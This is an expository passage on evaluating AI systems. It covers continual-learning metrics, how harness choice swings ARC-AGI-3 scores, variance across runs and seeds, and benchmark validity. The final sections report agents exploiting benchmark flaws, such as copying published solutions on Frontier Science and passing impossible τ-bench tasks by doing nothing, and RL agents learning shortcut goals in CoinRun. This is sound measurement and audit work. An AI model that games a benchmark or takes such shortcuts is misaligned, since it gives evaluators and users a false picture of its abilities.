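ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game. A user may also want to know whether learning one task helps a system with the next, and whether the system forgets the first. In 2017, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed measures of both that researchers still use. The system learns T tasks in order, and after each one the evaluator tests it on all T. The results form the accuracy matrix, where R(i, j) is the system's accuracy on task j after it has learned task i.

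Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the system learned them and the end:

BWT = [Σ R(T, i) − R(i, i)] / (T − 1), for i from 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer is the average advantage on a task the system has not yet learned:

FWT = [Σ R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] / (T − 1), for i from 2 to T

Here b(i) is the accuracy on task i before any learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured it on a network with random weights. For a pretrained model, the natural choice is its accuracy before the task sequence starts.

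Suppose a system learns to process invoices, then receipts, then contracts:

| Tested after | Invoices | Receipts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Invoices | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| Receipts | 80% | 85% | 40% |
| Contracts | 60% | 90% | 88% |

Backward transfer is [(60 − 90) + (90 − 85)] / 2, or −12.5 points. Forward transfer is [(30 − 10) + (40 − 10)] / 2, or +25 points. Earlier learning helped the system on later tasks, but the system also forgot some of what it had learned, and its final average accuracy of 79.3% doesn't show either effect.

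The single figure for backward transfer combines a loss of 30 points on invoices with a gain of 5 on receipts. *LifeMem* (2026), which tests ways for agents to reuse experience, uses this combined measure, so a negative value indicates forgetting. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages gains and losses separately and uses "backward transfer" for the gains alone. That figure can't be negative, so readers can't compare it directly with one from *LifeMem*.

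A full matrix for 50 tasks takes 2,500 tests for a single task order. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this testing by returning to one task, the probe, at intervals while the agent works through 100 others.

### When the order of the tasks changes the ranking

Yang and colleagues also gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders, repeating each order three times. The tasks came from LifelongAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark of linked exercises with databases, operating systems and stores of facts. One agent, Clin, had the best average performance in one order and the worst in the other. Two orders and three repetitions are too few to show how often rankings change this much, but relying on a ranking from one order is clearly risky.

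In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues controlled what the agents experienced before each probe. They counted one task as helpful to a second if showing the first as a worked example improved a language model's score on the second, and as harmful if it lowered the score. Three models voted on each pair. The eight agents then went through sequences in which either 70% of the tasks were helpful to the probe or 70% were harmful.

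On programming tasks, all eight agents did worse on the probe after mostly harmful sequences than they had after a short warm-up, with drops ranging from 0.8 to 14.3 points. Five also declined during mostly helpful sequences. Some decline is unsurprising because the warm-up contained only helpful tasks. Recent experience seemed to matter most. When five helpful tasks followed five harmful ones, seven of the eight agents improved at the next probe.

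With three tasks, an evaluator can run all six possible orders. With 50, there are too many to run, so the evaluator can draw several at random, use the same ones for every system, and report the spread of results along with the average. If users will always meet the tasks in a fixed order, such as from basic to advanced, the evaluator should test that order instead.

### What to reset, and when a test item is used up

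An agent can carry several things from one item to the next, and not all of them are learning:

| What carries over | Example | Treatment when measuring learning |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Earlier conversation, notes, saved procedures | Keep it in one run and erase it in a matching run |
| Weights | Changes made by training on earlier items | Keep them in one run and restore the original in the other |
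| Workspace | Files and database records from earlier work | Restore it for each item, unless the job builds on it |

An agent that finds last week's finished spreadsheet in its folder may do this week's job faster without having learned anything. Evaluators should therefore give the agent the same files in the run with memory and the run without it.

Once an agent has received feedback on a test question, it can store the question with the right answer and look it up next time, so a second score on that question would measure recall. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the first attempt, then giving the feedback, and never counting that item again. If they need to repeat an item, as with the probe in *PATH-Bench*, they have to stop the agent from storing anything from it. They also have to start every run from a saved copy of the original system, or notes from the first run will help in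 the second.

### Agents that keep memories

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison with an erased memory into its measure. Its tasks come from six fields, and each has a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by doing the task. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. It may run up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the organisers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

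Every system runs with and without memory. Its gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward with memory, r₀ is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible. A system that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 out of 1 has a gain of 25%, and so does one that goes from 0.6 to 0.7. The second system is still the better one to use, so Asawa and colleagues also report a reward score. On that scale, 0% is what GPT-5.4 achieves without memory and 100% is the maximum. These are six of the twelve systems they tested:

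| Model and memory | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (retrieves stored facts) | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (keeps a list of lessons) | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

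The notepad systems rank differently on the two measures, since Sonnet learned more from its notes but GPT-5.4 earned more reward. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and ACE, but not clearly for Mem0. Mem0 had the same gain as GPT-5.4 with its full history, and although Mem0's reward was lower, the margins of error overlap.

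On a set of tasks about interpreting medical studies, the best system's score stayed near zero with and without memory. Experts had judged the hidden pattern learnable, but until some system learns it, nobody can tell whether the tasks measure learning or are just too hard.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip, and in later levels it has to reuse its list of faults from the first level. The agents keep their notes throughout, while their weights stay fixed. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission per level. When the organisers allowed a second submission after feedback, it passed 47.7% of levels and completed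 28 tasks.

The extra submission raised the median system's pass rate by 5.3 points. That is weak evidence of learning from feedback, because a second try can succeed by luck. A control group given a second try without feedback would help separate the two. To measure what agents carry over between tasks, the benchmark's designers note, evaluators would also need a matching run that resets the agents' memory before each task. The published scores measure how well the agents perform, but without that comparison they don't show how much the agents learn.

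The results by level are also easy to misread, because a failure at any level counts as a failure at all later ones. With two submissions, Opus 5 passed level 1 in 86% of tasks and level 5 in 23%, but it didn't get steadily worse at the levels it reached. It reached level 4 in 47 tasks and passed it in 40 of them (85%), a higher rate than at level 2. This doesn't prove that it learned, since the tasks in which it reached level 4 may have been the easier ones.

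Some agents also rewrite their own procedures, add to a library of skills or retrain their weights. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found that adapting to new tasks can damage earlier abilities in all these agents, and in agents that only update their memories. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's procedure to handle difficult customer-service tasks, using changes proposed by GPT-5.1. The procedure grew longer and gained extra checks, some of which rejected good actions.

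Afterwards the agent solved 41.8% of simple tasks and 23.9% of difficult ones. A version that had to preserve the main features of the original procedure solved 52.8% and 33.4%, so preserving old abilities didn't weaken new ones here. Measuring forgetting would require comparing each version with the original procedure, which the 11-point difference on simple tasks doesn't do.

### Training, computation and money

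Counting moves or tasks leaves out what Chollet calls priors, the knowledge a system has before the test. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated an extreme case with a program that replays recorded human games and scores 100% on all the public games without exploring. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra practised on, so its move counts show how efficiently it played the new games, but not how much training it needed to play them that efficiently.

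Move counts also leave out computation. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning, tool use or failed attempts inside the model unless they change the state of the game. A system can write its own simulation of the game, try thousands of plans in it and then make a single real move. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to solve a maze game and predict how the guards would move. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

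The amount of computation allowed varies widely between tests of the same benchmark. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes the official competition, in which a system runs offline for nine hours on one graphics processor, from tests on the public games with unlimited use of commercial models. A system in the public-game tests could use far more computation to make the same number of moves.

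Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At the success rate in the public records, that is roughly $35 per completed game. By that measure, people cost about a tenth as much as Astra, even though Astra needed fewer moves. Prices depend heavily on the system, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from July 2026 that scored 100% on the easier public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game.

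More computation per move doesn't always cost more. With the same harness, Astra scored lower and cost more at its lowest reasoning setting (96.7%, $23,457) than at the high setting. In *Continual Learning Exam*, two OpenAI models both passed 33.2% of levels, but one cost $83 and the other $211. The more expensive model completed more tasks in full, 21 compared with 15.

The best measure of learning speed depends on which resource is scarce. A robot that can damage itself should learn in as few real movements as possible, and hours of computation between movements may be worthwhile. For an office assistant that can safely practise on copies of old files, the number of attempts matters less than money and time.

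## Fixing the test setup and repeating the runs

The memory and budget a system is given for a test sometimes affect its score more than the choice of model does. Evaluators have to fix such settings beforehand, and which ones they fix depends on what they are testing.

| Under test | What to hold constant | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Tasks, prompt, harness, tools and budget | Which model should a company build its own product on? |
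| A model with its harness | Tasks, outside help and total budget, with each supplier choosing the rest | Which finished assistant should an office buy? |
| A training method | Starting network, data, computation, tuning effort and the test, with several training runs per method | Does a new way of training robots work better than the old one? |

A company that plans to write its own harness needs a test that puts every model into the same bare harness, because otherwise it may pay for a model whose score came largely from software it won't have. The same test tells an office that wants a finished assistant little, since its staff will never use the models that way. An evaluator testing a training method has to train several models with it, because any one model is only a sample of what the method produces.

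A model's name may not identify the system either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry for the ARC-AGI-3 games that runs on an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model on the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored others at three bits per number. One version also swaps in different weights after six hours of play. A score from such an entry measures the whole entry, so someone who downloads the original model shouldn't expect to match it.

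### The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% on the semi-private set, the 55 unpublished games the foundation uses to test models over the internet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. All of them got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation held that future general systems wouldn't need outside help with a new task, so it excluded specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's 0.50%.

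The foundation already knew that a harness could greatly change a model's score. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then run them on all the public games. On a variant of the public game TR87, the "Duke harness" raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On BP35, another public game, the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness carried over to TR87 but not to BP35. This only partly supports the ARC Prize Foundation's conclusion that a harness built for known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones. The foundation also concluded that the format of the games wasn't what had kept Opus 4.6 at zero, which is better supported because the model could nearly master TR87 through the same interface.

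OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) identified a more specific obstacle. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply, but the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. Sol could therefore see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

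OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The games and the model were the same in both tests, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the setup. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed. The company also has an interest in promoting its own interface. Still, its explanation is plausible, because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and the official harness removed that reasoning.

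The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. These scores don't show which model is better, because Sol's comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official harness.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. General-purpose settings were acceptable if their makers hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that parity was a problem when providers used different settings, but he could accept it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

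Some systems are hard to classify under that rule. NVIDIA (2026) first used its general-purpose agent AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3 through tools written for the games. Using Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public set. NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30%, which matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private set, so some of the 70-point difference may come from differences between the two sets of games rather than from AVO.

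A cleaner comparison is possible for Sol. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran it on the same public games in a harness called Schema. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

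Part of that figure comes from reruns. Whenever a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. With one retry after each failure, a system that passes a game on 60% of its attempts would have a pass rate of 84% without being any better at the game. Zeng and colleagues also report 98.98% on the public set for a run that started with Opus 4.8 and switched to Claude Fable 5 for the games with low scores, so that score is for the two models combined.

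### One model, two harnesses, twelve scores

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
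|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". Changing the reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but barely three in the other, so a finding about the value of reasoning in one harness wouldn't hold in the other.

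The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every setting. It used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast on 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting from the public and semi-private sets. These figures cover only combinations where Astra solved the game in both harnesses, so they exclude the tokens and time used in failed runs.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both are semi-private scores, but they came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the outlet's own coverage made the same comparison. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which is still an eightfold increase.

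ARC Prize then decided to publish both kinds of result, labeled by harness. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to test what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. This seems right, because the Standard result would mislead a buyer of OpenAI's service, while the Provider Adapter result would mislead someone comparing models without those features. Even the Standard harness standardizes only the evaluator's side of the interface, since a provider may run its own tools behind it.

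A separate summary table, ARC Prize's *Results*, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100.00% appear in the same column, which encourages the comparison that misled reporters in September.

The foundation's results of 4 December 2026 covered both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the provider's, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%. Faisal doesn't name the set of games, but it was almost certainly the semi-private one, because ARC Prize's testing policy reserves that set for official tests of such models and the two higher figures match those in ARC Prize's summary table.

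| Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's memory features | Another harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.35% (Schema, with reruns) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | – | – | 100% (AVO) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | – |
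| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | – |

The gap between Fable 5.2's 97.7% and 81.2% suggests that the higher score also came from the provider's harness. If it did, the choice of harness determines whether Fable or Astra ranks first.

A reader also cannot convert public scores into semi-private ones. In its April paper, the ARC Prize Foundation describes the public games as materially easier. In its later testing policy, it calls them harder than the semi-private games and expects lower scores on them. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit the paper's description, but they come from one model.

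### Budgets, tools and missing answers

A spending limit affects which systems can show what they can do. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, one of them almost five times the limit. The amount an evaluator actually spent is therefore more informative than the official limit.

Spending more did not raise Astra's score. Its cheapest run scored highest, and in the Standard harness the "low" and "extra high" settings each cost about $38,000 but scored 17.5% and 59.3%. One likely reason is that a model that can't solve a level keeps playing, and adding to the cost, until it reaches the limit on moves. Evaluators who want to measure the effect of extra computation should test each system at several budgets and publish the score and cost of each run, as the foundation did here.

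Contest entries run under much tighter limits. Frieder's best version scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. ("Public" here means the running ranking on the contest site Kaggle, not the 25 public games.) Faisal reports that the final winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the ranking that uses the foundation's fully private games. Both figures are below Astra's best semi-private score, but they come from other games or other rankings, and from systems that had to run offline. They would be more useful than Astra's result to someone choosing software for a single offline machine.

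Access to tools can also change what a score measures. By default, ARC Prize does not let models run code on its side. It rules out web search because searches could leak private games onto the internet.

Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for missing answers. If a model returns 950 answers to 1,000 questions and 760 are right, it scores 80% on the questions it answered and 76% overall. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts missing outputs as wrong. The foundation's testing software, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, retries when a structured reply has an invalid format. Either rule is defensible, but scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same one.

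### How much one test run can show

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score when it repeats a test. ARC Prize publishes only one run of each setting, so nobody can tell, for instance, whether Astra would always do worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none.

The number of test items also limits how precise a score can be. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the average that unlimited items would give. When each item earns between 0 and 1 and the average is p, the standard error from sampling n items is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For Astra's 62.7% on 55 games, that bound is 6.5 points. The 37-point difference between the harnesses is far too large to be explained by which games the foundation happened to include.

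Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 8.1 if we treat the two scores as independent. Testing on another 55 games might well reverse the order. Comparing the models game by game would give a more precise estimate of the lead, because both played the same games and a hard game tends to lower both scores.

Choosing the best of several results biases the score upward. If six runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will be about 1.3 points above the true value on average. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.99%. The first figure equals the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private score at the "max" setting in the provider's harness, and the second is close to the score at "high",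 so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two runs. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, so differences of that size between launch-day scores deserve little attention.

### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance too. Random numbers determine a network's initial weights and the order of its examples, and in reinforcement learning they also affect which actions the system tries. A starting number called the seed fixes all these choices. Training runs with different seeds produce different systems, even with identical data and code.

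In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that comparing averages from a few runs can suggest an improvement that doesn't exist. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed. Then they divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a researcher using a standard statistical test would have concluded that the groups came from different methods.

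Averaging five runs therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable result, and some researchers used fewer, or averaged only their best ones. But more runs take a lot of computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to draw sound conclusions from a handful of runs. They trained several well-known methods many times on a set of Atari games to see what a researcher with only a few of those runs would have concluded. Small samples were often misleading about which method was better and by how much.

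They recommend two tools. The first is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Take eight scores, as percentages of a human player's:

0, 5, 30, 40, 60, 90, 100, 675

Their mean is 125, which suggests that the system is better than a person, but one extraordinary score makes the mean that high. The median is 50, and it would stay at 50 if the 90 became 300. The interquartile mean is (30 + 40 + 60 + 90) / 4, or 55. It excludes the outlier and still uses half of the data. A user who cares most about the worst failures would also need the lowest quarter of the scores, which the interquartile mean discards, so the evaluator should publish all the scores.

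The second tool is a bootstrap interval, which estimates how much the result would change with other seeds:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains spans the 95% interval.

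The method can't reveal a kind of outcome that none of the runs produced. If one training run in ten fails completely, three runs will miss it 73% of the time, and the interval will then be too narrow. The method also treats the tasks as fixed, so it doesn't cover how the AI system would do on other games.

### Models that developers train only once

Pretraining a large language model costs so much that developers usually do it once, and comparisons between such models use one training run each. Evidence about the effect of the random seed comes mostly from smaller models and from fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat.

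In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they report accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, the same models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Models that score almost the same on a familiar kind of test can therefore behave very differently on an unfamiliar one, and one model's result on the swapped sentences would not have reliably predicted the others'.

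Pretraining seems to be steadier, at least at small scale. *PolyPythias* (Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten seeds per size. Most runs developed similarly, though a few went wrong. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Lovish Madaan and colleagues, 2024) trained ten models of about seven billion parameters to estimate how large a difference on common benchmarks has to be to be meaningful. These models are small by current standards, and nobody has published ten pretraining runs of a leading model.

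A developer who has trained a large model only once can still report its score. To claim that the training method caused an improvement, the developer should repeat the comparison on smaller models with several seeds, and repeat the fine-tuning on the large model. These repeats don't measure how much the result would change if the large model were pretrained again, so the developer should make the claim cautiously.

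### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests a new training method on 500 questions, and the trained model answers 70% correctly. The laboratory knows from earlier work that accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error from having only 500 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 points.

The two errors are independent, so their squares add up. With R training runs, all tested on the same questions:

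standard error = √(4²/R + 2.05²)

One run gives √(16 + 4.2), or about 4.5 points. Five runs give √(3.2 + 4.2), or about 2.7. More runs reduce only the first term, because every run faces the same 500 questions. (Averaging over runs can also reduce the second term a little, so the formula is slightly cautious.) The table shows what the laboratory would gain from more runs or more questions:

| Training runs | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
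|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |

With a single run, writing 1,500 more questions would hardly help. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it is 61% to 79% with one run and 65% to 75% with five. If the laboratory had to estimate the 4 points from those same five runs, it should use a wider interval.

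Now suppose the old method averages 67%, also over five runs. Even if testing both methods on the same questions removed all the error due to the questions, variation between seeds would still give the difference a standard error of √(16/5 + 16/5), or 2.5 points. A 3-point lead would therefore be weak evidence that the new method is better.

Someone who wants to buy the trained model can ignore the seeds, because the buyer will get that particular model, however chance affected its training. The buyer needs to consider only the 2.05 points, plus any variation between repeated tests of the model.

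### What to state with a score

Readers can judge a score and compare it with others if the evaluator states:

- what was under test, with the exact version of the model and any compression of its weights
- the set of test items, how many there were, and whether they were public
- the prompt, the required form of the answer, and any worked examples
- the harness and its version, including what it kept, summarised or deleted, and when it reset the memory
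- the tools available, such as code execution or web search
- the reasoning setting and any settings that control randomness in the answers
- the limits on moves, tokens, time, hardware and money, and how much of each the system used
- the treatment of invalid answers, timeouts and retries
- the number of training runs and of test runs, with the result of each, and the rule for choosing among them if the score doesn't include them all
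- the method of averaging, and an interval that names the sources of variation it covers: items, test runs or training runs
- who ran the test, and any change to the figure since its first publication.

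## Checking what a pass or a failure shows about the ability

Even a fully documented score doesn't show how the system achieved it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour produces right answers or rewards, so if a shortcut works as well as the intended method, the system may learn the shortcut and its developers may never notice. A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

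### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such a shortcut. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, while the rest of the level varied. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably.

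The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agents' success in training had at least two explanations: they had learned to fetch the coin, or they had learned to run right. Both produce the same behaviour when the coin is at the right end, so testing on more levels of that kind could not have distinguished them. Moving the coin while keeping the rest of the level the same does distinguish them, because an agent that had learned to fetch the coin would then behave differently from one that had learned to run right.

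A third explanation was that the agents were heading for the wall. To check this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so two parts of one agent had learned different shortcuts.

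An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a trivial baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, even though its score looks like partial success on its own.

Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a shortcut when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

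More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents kept relying on the reward's usual location until it had varied over quite a large area. Evaluators should therefore find out which features always occurred together in training and separate them in the test.

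### Two conditions for a benchmark

Faults in a benchmark can create further shortcuts, especially when an agent can use files, tools and websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

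Suppose the task is to repair a program. If the repaired version is in a folder the agent can read, the benchmark lacks task validity, because the agent can succeed by copying it. If the automatic tests accept a faulty repair, the benchmark lacks outcome validity.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the flaws had large effects:

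| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can reach the test material | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

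In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. But the idle agent could pass only the impossible requests, so its higher score doesn't mean the GPT-4o agent was useless. Reporting scores for possible and impossible requests separately would have made the difference between the agents obvious.

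### What agents did with the shortcuts

A flaw matters less if no agent exploits it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues examined records of what agents did and asked whether each benchmark's protocol, its whole procedure from task to score, made the intended ability necessary for success.

For each run, an AI judge received the benchmark's rules and could consult the agent's actions, its submission and the scoring record. It had to find evidence for three links:

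1. The benchmark made a shortcut available.
2. The agent used it.
3. The result earned credit that the intended ability had not earned.

An agent that opened a file of answers but didn't use it would not count. The one exception to the second link was when the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission, which made the score misleading even though the agent had not tried to exploit anything.

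The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The judge found misleading credit in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 24 of 36 (66.7%) on AutoLab. The rate was 21.7% or lower everywhere else, and five sets of runs had no cases.

The Frontier Science rate covers only runs that passed. Out of all 960 attempts, about a third earned misleading credit. The rates for five other benchmarks don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had picked out runs that already looked suspicious.

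The judge also made mistakes. In 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 where the agent copied from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 where the agent worked out the answer.

In most of the Frontier Science cases, an agent found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. That may satisfy someone who wants a research assistant, but it makes the score poor evidence that the agent can derive such results itself, which is what the benchmark was meant to measure.

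For five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the score with one obtained without the shortcut. The shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had constructed at least one of these cases as a probe. In that case, the order of the variables in a data set gave away much of the answer, and using it raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. These five selected cases show how large the inflation can be, but they are not enough to estimate its usual size.

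### Failures that hide an ability

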